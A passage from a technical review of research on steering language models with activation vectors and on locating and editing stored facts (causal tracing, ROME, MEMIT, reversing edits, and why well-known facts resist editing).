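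The rates appear to be averages over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong. A concept that succeeded on every instruction at nine of the 45 strengths and failed at the rest would score 20%. Surface concepts could therefore score low because they work over a narrower range of strengths, even if they do as well as the others at their best strength. Some concepts in the dataset did go from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths.

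The levels also differ in how strict the test is. The surface list includes "response with exactly 3 bullet points", which Fan and colleagues say seems impossible to steer, and several other concepts that require an exact count or a fixed closing phrase. A stronger vector might produce more bullet points, but applying it constantly doesn't make the model stop at three. In contrast, an answer can pass as "the persona of a consultant (structured, actionable)" in many ways, and "response mentions music" requires only one mention.

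### Why too much strength fails

In every model, success rose with strength and then fell again, an inverted U. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar pattern for single words from a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and has no layers between the steered hidden state and the output weights. For each word $w$, let $M(w)$ be the average log-probability of $w$ after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. Steering with the mean difference at strength $\alpha$ then gives

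$$p_\alpha(w)\propto p_0(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}$$

where $p_0(w)$ is the word's probability before steering. In an invented example, the concept is joy and the next word can be "fine" ($M=0$), "happy" ($M=2$) or "ecstatic" ($M=3$).

| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | <0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

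The probability of "happy" rises at first because its $M$ is above the average for the words the model is likely to choose. Stronger steering raises that average, and once the average exceeds 2, "happy" starts to lose probability to "ecstatic". At a strength of 4, the concept is more present than at any lower strength, but the model picks the same word most of the time. The total probability of the joyful words never falls, but success in ASTEER does, because success also requires a sensible answer.

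In a real transformer, a normalisation step before the output layer fixes the length of the final hidden state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a long enough steering vector stops the prompt from affecting the output. They also show that the model's prediction error on its training text grows with the square of the steering strength when that strength is near zero. This is expected of a perfectly trained model, because its error starts at the lowest possible value.

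Tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly matched the theory. As steering got stronger, the probability of many individual words rose and then fell, and the share of answers that a judge model classified as showing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions arose partly because punctuation marks became the most likely next token and ruined the text.

The strength at which a word peaks also depends on the prompt, so a single strength for a concept is a compromise. In ASTEER, the useful range differed between prompts, though less than it did between concepts. It also differed greatly between methods: in two of the models, probe directions needed a strength about 20 times higher than mean differences did. A strength that works for one vector therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

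### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the whole text. Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates up to six tokens with the steered model, runs the unsteered model on the same tokens, and compares the hidden states at several layers. Because the tokens are identical, any difference comes from steering. Decision trees use these comparisons, the steering strength and the length of the vector to predict one of the three outcomes.

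SteerBoost's predictions were scored with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. F1 combines how often a predicted outcome is right with how many cases of that outcome the predictor finds, and a perfect predictor scores 1. With mean differences, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts it had trained on, and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 concepts that were not in its training data. It predicted over-steering best and often misclassified successes as under-steering.

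The first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the information the trees used. The most useful comparisons measured whether the later layers moved the hidden state in the direction of the steering vector, which mattered more than how far they moved it. But part of the score came from two much simpler inputs, the steering strength and the vector's length, which alone gave 0.52 to 0.64 on unseen concepts.

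SteerBoost can help choose a steering strength by trying the most promising ones first, which achieved about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. However, it has to steer the model before it can predict anything, so its accuracy isn't evidence that a representation's strength, measured before steering, predicts steerability.

### From a general intention to an exact phrase

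Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, used levels of a different kind in their benchmark, SteerEval, where each level narrows the one above. A first-level target might be to express enthusiasm, the second to do so through celebratory emphasis, and the third to use the word "hooray". Other third-level targets include the phrase "self-authored", for a personality that values autonomy, and an opening bracket followed by "i.e.,", for redundant language.

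They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and chose the steering strength for each concept on a few validation questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table averages the scores over the three models and the benchmark's three main domains (language features, sentiment and personality).

| Method | General intention | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
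|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompting | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |

Both ASTEER and Xu and colleagues' dataset show little or no difference between broad and intermediate concepts, and a large drop for the most specific ones. The middle level did best in ASTEER. Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become finer, but in their data the mean difference scored the same for general intentions as for the manner of expression, and its score fell sharply only for exact wording.

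The drop is much larger in SteerEval, probably because its third level requires one particular phrase. ASTEER's surface list also includes uppercase, emojis and answers in Chinese, which can affect the whole text. Surface form isn't always hard to steer in SteerEval either. For general intentions, steering with the mean difference scored 2.86 on language features and 2.82 on personality. How narrowly success is defined seems to matter more than whether the target concerns form or meaning.

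A badly chosen steering strength probably doesn't explain the failures on exact wording. For 18 of the 24 exact-wording targets in Gemma, the search returned a strength of 1, its lowest result for any target. This is probably because no strength produced the phrase in the validation answers, which left no basis for choosing one over another.

The failures aren't good evidence of weak representation. Prompting reliably produced the exact wording, so the models could follow the requirement. RePS often produced the wording too, by adding a single vector. A word such as "hooray" also has little responsiveness, because it is very unlikely in most answers. If Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each answer, they may also have diluted the word's signal, as in PoolBench.

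They also used the same layer for every concept in a given model. In all such rankings, some concepts may look hard to steer only because the researchers chose a poor layer or built the vector badly.

### Hard concepts that a better vector could steer

The clearest support for this explanation comes from Beaglehole and colleagues' benchmark of 512 concepts, which include fears, moods, experts in particular fields, personas and people who love a particular place. To build a vector for a concept, the researchers show the model hundreds of short statements and ask for its thoughts. In half the prompts, they first instruct the model to, for example, personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They then compare the hidden states at the end of the prompts with and without the instruction.

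Each prompt ends with four formatting tokens that open the model's turn and carry no content of their own. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, found that steering success depends heavily on which token is used. The table gives steering success in Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, for mean differences built from the first or third of these tokens, or from whichever token attends most to the instruction at each layer.

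| Concepts | First token | Third token | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 73 | 6 | 76 |
| Lovers of a place | 72 | 15 | 77 |
| Personas | 39 | 49 | 60 |
| Experts | 9 | 43 | 61 |
| Moods | 54 | 97 | 98 |

Fears are among the easiest concepts to steer with the first token but the hardest with the third. Experts are the hardest with the first token and do far better with the third. Experimenters who tried only one of these positions could therefore disagree about which kinds of concept the model represents well, depending on the position they chose.

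The original benchmark used the third token and the recursive feature machine, a more complex method than the mean difference. The method repeatedly fits a nonlinear predictor and finds the directions the predictor is most sensitive to. It steered 49% of concepts, and choosing the token by attention raised this to 78%.

Davarmanesh and colleagues raised it further, to 95%, by changing the training labels. The usual labels treat every prompt with the instruction as fully showing the concept, but an instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Each new label is instead the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. Trying a wider range of steering strengths with the old labels gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from the new labels.

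The 95% isn't comparable with ASTEER's success rates. For the 95% figure, GPT-4o checked whether an answer of at most 20 words showed the concept, and it didn't score fluency separately. Each concept's score is the share of five questions on which steering succeeded, using the best result across all strengths for each question. ASTEER's rates include the failures at every strength.

The gain was also less consistent in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the new labels raised success from 75% to 83%. In Llama-3.1-70B, they lowered it from 83% to 73%, and with three times as much training data, the two kinds of label did about equally well. The benchmark contains no formatting concepts, so it can't show whether a better vector would have helped at ASTEER's lowest level.

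These results are consistent with the prediction that strong representation makes steering easier, because a vector from a better token may also separate the examples better. But they mean that a low separability score at one token is weak evidence that the model represents the concept poorly.

### How much a better search helps

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the layer and the steering strength explain why some concepts steer more easily than others. "Rank-1" means steering with a single vector. The researchers searched for the best combination of layer and strength for 20 concepts, including humour, hedging, flattery and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each search had 50 trials, and the score, from 0 to 100, was the average of a concept mark and a coherence mark.

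Before steering, they measured how well the differences between paired prompts agreed at each layer, using the average cosine similarity between every two differences at the last token of the prompt. When all the differences have the same length, this is roughly the square of the directional agreement that Braun and colleagues used. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable strength, and the best layers varied between concepts.

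Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, or by about 40%. The best score changed by only 0.16 points. The limit noticeably hurt eight of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points. Searching the middle 15 layers for every concept would also save trials, and comparing the two methods would show how much of the saving comes from geometry.

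Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists and that the hard part is finding where and how strongly to apply it. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than the score suggests, because a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept already gets 50.

### Concept granularity

Some concepts remained harder to steer than others even after a search over layers and steering strengths. Robertson and colleagues explain part of this difference with concept granularity, which measures how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another.

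Each vector comes from five pairs of opposing instructions, each applied to 100 questions. For example, one pair might tell the model to be humorous or serious, and another to joke or stay factual. For a question about taxes, the two pairs may produce differences that point in similar directions. For a question about gardening, the two differences may again be similar to each other but point in a different direction from the tax ones, so a single average vector fits neither question well.

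If $\gamma$ is the average cosine similarity between differences for the same question and $A$ is the average over all differences, granularity is

$$G=\frac{\gamma}{A}$$

With $\gamma=0.6$ and $A=0.4$, granularity is 1.5, so the direction depends on the question. If both are 0.6, granularity is 1, and knowing the question makes no difference. Granularity can also fall below 1, because differences for the same question always come from different instructions, while about a fifth of the other comparisons share an instruction. In Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged only from 0.73 to 1.18 across the 20 concepts.

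Across the three models, concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores ($r=-0.46$) and needed more trials ($r=0.44$, rank correlation 0.37). Granularity explains about a fifth of the variation in best scores. That correlation is also less certain than it would be with 60 independent data points, because the 60 points come from the same 20 concepts.

The geometry of the examples therefore still predicted part of the difference after the search had removed most of the effect of a poorly chosen layer or steering strength. This is better evidence than a correlation at one fixed layer, although the relationship is weaker than those in the questionnaire studies.

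Granularity doesn't closely follow ASTEER's levels. In Gemma 3 27B, it was highest for references to books and news media, for numbers and for charts, and lowest for hallucination and references to cryptography, so topics appear at both ends.

Robertson and colleagues attribute high granularity to how the model represents a concept. This is supported by the fact that concepts ranked similarly across models by the share of variation in direction that came from the question, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. But they measured this share at a single token position, and on the 512-concept benchmark, using a different position often made a hard concept steerable. Measuring granularity at several positions would show whether it is as fixed as they suggest.

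### Topics and formats in expert routing

A different kind of intervention reversed the ranking of formats and topics by ease of steering. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token in each layer, by changing which experts the router selected instead of adding a vector to the hidden state.

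For each concept, they recorded which expert received the highest router score at each layer for related words, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion. While the model wrote, they raised the router score of the expert that had ranked first most often in each middle layer. To make sure the model wasn't just repeating the words used to choose the experts, they chose the experts with Chinese words and measured English ones. In the main experiment, religion words were 7.1 times as likely, and money words 3.6 times as likely, as when they raised the scores of random experts.

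Of nine concepts, religion and money steered strongly and law weakly. The other six (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time) did not steer reliably. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether the rarity of a concept's words or their distinctness from other concepts' words explained the differences, but each measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with steerability. With only nine concepts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so these results do not rule out either explanation.

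How often a concept's words shared an expert didn't explain the order either. Money steered well even though its words shared an expert only 48% of the time. This measure roughly corresponds to the directional agreement of steering vectors, but the two may behave differently. The concept ranking may also depend on the model, because the effect on religion words shrank to 1.3 times in OLMoE and disappeared in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

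Even in Qwen3, steering toward a topic hardly changed the text. The per-token probability of a religion word rose to only 0.8%, which gives about a 15% chance of seeing one in 20 tokens. Steering toward a format had a much larger effect. When the researchers sent a colon in Python code to the experts that usually handle the colon in clock times, the share of digits in the continuation rose from 9% to 79%.

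Their explanation is that a format can sustain itself, because each digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. Religion words may not make further religion words more likely in the same way.

This disagrees with ASTEER less than it seems to. One steered continuation, "188108824081", counts as a success by its share of digits, but ASTEER's judge would probably have labelled it over-steered. Self-reinforcement could even help explain why surface concepts did badly in ASTEER. If a format keeps going once it starts, there may be few steering strengths at which the model uses it and still answers the question. Fan and colleagues' example of over-steering is an answer that turns into an endless row of emojis.

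The ranking of topics may also depend on which words the researchers count. Raising the scores of the nature experts made religion words more likely and nature words less likely, and raising the scores of the law experts promoted religion words about as much as law words. Religion may therefore have ranked first partly because its words are easy to promote, even through experts chosen for another topic.

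## Locating a fact and editing it

Unlike steering, knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so researchers have to decide which ones to change. They often find where the model holds a fact and edit there, assuming that a fact is easiest to change where it is most strongly represented. In this section, strength means the tracing effect, which is how much of a lost answer comes back when a researcher restores part of the model's computation at a given layer.

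### Tracing a fact to a layer

In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the hidden state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which of these contributions a model needs to recall a fact.

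The method runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input numbers for "Space Needle", so the input no longer identifies the building. In the last run, they keep the noise but put back one of the saved hidden states. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried information needed for the prediction.

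In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They express the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If restoring a layer brought the probability back to 0.47, its tracing effect would be 0.51.

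Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. Restoring the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

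### Writing a new value for one key

Meng and colleagues used this account to design an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP first turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activations, $\mathbf{k}$, and then multiplies the list by a weight matrix $W$ to produce its output. ROME treats $W$ as a store of keys and values. The activations at the end of "Space Needle" are the key, and the output $W\mathbf{k}$ is the value, which contains the information the layer retrieves about the Space Needle.

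To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key, $\mathbf{k}_*$, by averaging the activations over texts that end in "Space Needle" but begin with different random words. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value, $\mathbf{v}_*$, that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not turn into something else. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the old key retrieves the new value:

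$$\hat{W}=W+\frac{(\mathbf{v}_*-W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top\mathbf{k}_*}$$

$C$ records how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any key $\mathbf{k}$, the edit adds the vector $\mathbf{v}_*-W\mathbf{k}_*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top\mathbf{k}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top\mathbf{k}_*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and should be close to 0 for most other keys. ROME therefore amounts to a steering vector with a built-in detector, like the edit that GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model. The detector corrects for the usual variation in keys, much as the Fisher discriminant corrects for variation in hidden states.

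To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for nearly all the original prompts and for 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, the right answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the target facts almost as reliably, but the right answer was still more likely for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

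The edits generalised best to rewordings when they were made in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Tracing had identified the same region, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

### Testing the link fact by fact

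Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. They then edited the fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

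ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, usually edit within layers 4–9. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside that range, in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME still changed them. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit ($r=-0.13$), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

A regression using only the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

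The 94.7% makes the result look more decisive than it is. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failed edits at the last layer. That left very little for tracing, or anything else, to explain. The score on reworded prompts is a better test because more of its variation had other causes. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added only 2.4 percentage points, or about 3% of the remainder.

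The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

One possible explanation is that most facts are spread over so many layers that every edit hits part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. For each of these, at most three layers besides the peak had at least half of the peak's effect. The choice of layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in edit success, and tracing added only 0.2 points. Even for these facts, then, tracing gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The analysis does not test whether concentrated facts are easier to edit overall, which would be hard to tell with ROME because nearly all its edits succeed.

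### Redefining the edit

Causal tracing recovers "Seattle" from a noisy input, which is quite different from replacing "Seattle" with "Paris". Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks to test whether tracing would predict editing success when the edit was more like the trace. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five layers. The table shows the range of $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) across the methods and the largest increase in $R^2$ from tracing for any of them.

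| Task | Effect on the Space Needle prompt | $R^2$ from layer alone | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (original task) | Makes "Paris" more likely | 0.68–0.95 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Makes the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 0.07–0.75 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Makes "Seattle" less likely | 0.64–0.93 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Makes "Seattle" even more likely | 0.38–0.91 | 0.011 |
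| Fact forcing | Makes "Seattle" likely despite the noise | 0.35–0.70 | 0.032 |

The results for erasure are the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help remove it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target answer as the trace. With five-layer fine-tuning, tracing explained about 9% of the variation in editing success that the choice of layer left unexplained. But fact forcing has no obvious practical use, and editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

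According to Hase and colleagues, tracing results don't predict where editing works because a model builds up an answer gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows which layers carry the fact now, but an edit's success depends on whether the edited layer could carry a new one. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can help find the middle region but not choose a layer within it.

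Tracing may also be too unstable to assign a fact to one layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with the wording "is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. There may therefore be no single layer where the model stores a given fact. This instability can't fully explain the null result, because Hase and colleagues' rewrite score used the same prompt as the trace.

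The correlation across layers between average tracing effects and average editing success also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, this one uses averages, so it provides little evidence about individual facts. So there is currently no good evidence that a sharply located fact is easier to edit, though the most direct test covers only two older models.

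### Successful edits at random locations

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where a model stores something, also has problems. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested it for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, using the method that Li and colleagues had used on TruthfulQA. Each layer's attention consists of parallel units called heads. From the model's 1,024 heads, the method selects the 16 where a probe best separates true answers from false ones.

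Steering these heads with mean differences made answers more truthful and informative than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This is only limited evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness, because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. A head where the examples separated poorly would also get a noisy vector.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Like a ROME edit, each trained edit adds a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the current activations. The edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, and edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full training, although none of the five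 had high probe accuracy.

The other 19 did not match it, so the location still made some difference. The selected heads were also slightly better at changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers. The most important result for whether strength predicts steerability is that separability predicted where a mean-difference edit would work, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers optimised the edit for each location.

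Truthfulness is a general tendency, so the result might not apply to single facts, but ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggests that it does. An edit that works at a given layer shows that the layer can influence the answer, not that the answer was stored there.

### Reversing edits with one mask

If editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris had overwritten "Seattle", removing the edit's influence shouldn't bring "Seattle" back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by training a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits from ten types of relation to make the original answers more likely than the new ones, while removing few weights and changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They then applied the mask to edits of facts it had not been trained on.

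| Model | ROME: weights removed | ROME: unseen edits reversed | MEMIT: weights removed | MEMIT: unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more likely than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edits were reversed. With it, 60% to 78% of the unseen edits met a stricter standard, where the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

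ROME adds a matrix to the old weights, so subtracting that matrix would restore the model exactly. Holmov and colleagues' mask, however, reversed edits without any information about which fact had changed. The mask can't have supplied the original answers to facts outside its training data, so the edited models must still have contained them. A successful edit therefore changes the model's answer but may leave the stored fact in place.

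Holmov and colleagues also examined how the edits suppress the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit from 0.13 to 4.55, about a 35-fold increase. Attention in later layers then added far more to the new answer than it normally adds to the original one, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed most of this extra contribution. Holmov and colleagues call the effect overattention and argue that it outweighs the original fact.

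The measurements don't fully establish that the model attends more to the edited token. Attention could also contribute more because it copies a much stronger signal, using the same mechanism that Meng and colleagues think passes on ordinary facts. The original fact could survive in either case.

When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need the masked weights, which the drop shows is true of most edits, though more than a third still succeeded without them. Suppression could also explain why related answers often don't change with the edited fact, a known weakness of these methods. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still give answers that only make sense if it is in Seattle.

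### Facts spread over many neurons

Work on individual neurons suggests why the original answer is so hard to remove. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to find which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

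The same neuron can also contribute to different facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Switching the neuron off to weaken one fact could also weaken the other.

A distributed fact can still be easy to edit in ROME's sense. One signal strong enough to outweigh the others is enough to make a model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and many layers can supply it. Erasing "Seattle" is harder because it requires disabling every route by which the model could recover that answer. A fact could therefore be widely distributed, easy to override and hard to erase, and still have neurons that researchers can readily interpret.

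The same problem affects unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

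## Well-known, rare and overlapping facts: which resist editing

In this section, strength means how firmly a model learned a fact, whether measured by how often the training text pairs the subject with the answer, the subject's popularity or the probability of the answer. If an edit suppresses the old answer without erasing it, as Holmov and colleagues found, a firmly learned fact could be harder to replace than a weakly learned one, so strength would hinder editing even if it helps steering.

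*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of editing's side effects, defines reliability as success on the original prompt, generalisation as success on rewordings of it, and locality as unchanged answers to unrelated questions. A fact's strength could affect an edit's result on one of these tests and not the others.

### Edits given in the prompt

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities in the text. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and also cover phrases such as "the team" that refer to an entity without naming it. The researchers could therefore count how many passages mention both entities in a fact, such as France and Paris. This count tracked the models' accuracy better than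 page views for the fact's subject, the usual stand-in for how well a model knows a fact.

They tested edits on a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on the whole text six times. They put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights: "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". For each question they tried up to 50 false answers, each of the right type and mentioned together with the subject somewhere in the training text. They repeated the test every 100,000 training steps, slightly less than one pass through the text (about 110,000 steps).

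Edits succeeded most often when the subject and the original answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, and less often when they had appeared together in 100 or more. How often the subject had appeared with the false answer mattered less, but edits also worked better when the two had rarely appeared together.

The difference developed during training. After 10,000 steps, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, depending on the group. After about one pass through the text, strongly associated facts had become hard to edit. For weakly associated facts, success fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training, and fell again at the end.

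Some of the weak facts that Gottesman and colleagues tested may have been missing from the model altogether. They kept every question that at least one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) had answered correctly, so the other checkpoints may not have stored the original answer. A model can follow the prompt more easily when it has no competing answer stored. The same problem affects a related finding that edits to the final model succeeded more often for facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training. Each additional switch multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7. Testing only facts that the same checkpoint could recall would distinguish weakly stored facts from missing ones.

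### Popular facts and reworded prompts

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested ROME and MEMIT, which edit a model's weights. They sorted the facts in CounterFact by three measures of popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in the Wikidata database, and the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the answer.

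As popularity rose, editing success stayed high on the original prompts, falling only slightly, but fell much more on reworded prompts. The gaps from the average on reworded prompts were about 14 points for ROME and 11 for MEMIT when popularity was measured by page views, 21 and 13 by links, and 9 and 7 by paths. So popularity hardly hinders writing a new answer, but it makes the model less likely to give that answer when the prompt is reworded.

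The number of paths is the only one of these measures that concerns the particular fact, and it had the smallest effect. How much else the model has learned about the subject may matter more, since any of it could lead back to the old answer. Popularity is also a rough measure of strength. For most types of relation, its rank correlation with whether Llama 2 could recall the fact was only 0.1 to 0.3.

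Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 chat with edited models about topics related to 50 successful MEMIT edits. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model went back to the original answer, and in another 22% it took back the new answer without settling on either. Openly doubting the new answer was even more effective at undoing edits, cutting success from 99.9% to 17% for ROME and 24% for MEMIT.

Hsueh and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues' work as evidence that edited models revert more easily to popular facts. That is plausible, but Ma and colleagues did not test it. Their popularity analysis counted how often the new answer appeared, and a model that fails to give the new answer may give a third one rather than the original. They did not break down the 50 conversations by popularity.

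Other work also suggests that old answers remain available after editing. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered many original answers from models edited with MEMIT, using only the prompt. Under the logit lens, the original answer gained probability at about the same layers as in the unedited model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly describes models that give the new answer after ordinary fine-tuning but, when asked to check, accept both the old and new answers as correct. Editing a fact again doesn't necessarily help, since *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that repeated editing made more answers revert to the original.

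Standard benchmarks such as CounterFact and zsRE probably make editing look easier than it is. Their subjects typically have hundreds or thousands of page views a month, while those in the quiz dataset TriviaQA more often have tens of thousands. Before editing, Llama 2 gave the original answer to only 32% of CounterFact prompts, or 57% when the prompt included worked examples. The original answer was already no more likely than the new one for 16% of the facts in CounterFact and 43% of those in zsRE.

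### Unlikely new answers

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, measured the new answer instead of the old one. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a new answer $o^*$, they define

$$\text{perplexingness}=-\log P_{\text{before}}(o^*\mid s,r)$$

and measure an edit's failure by the same formula after editing. The table gives the correlation between the two over 2,000 CounterFact facts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights.

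| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

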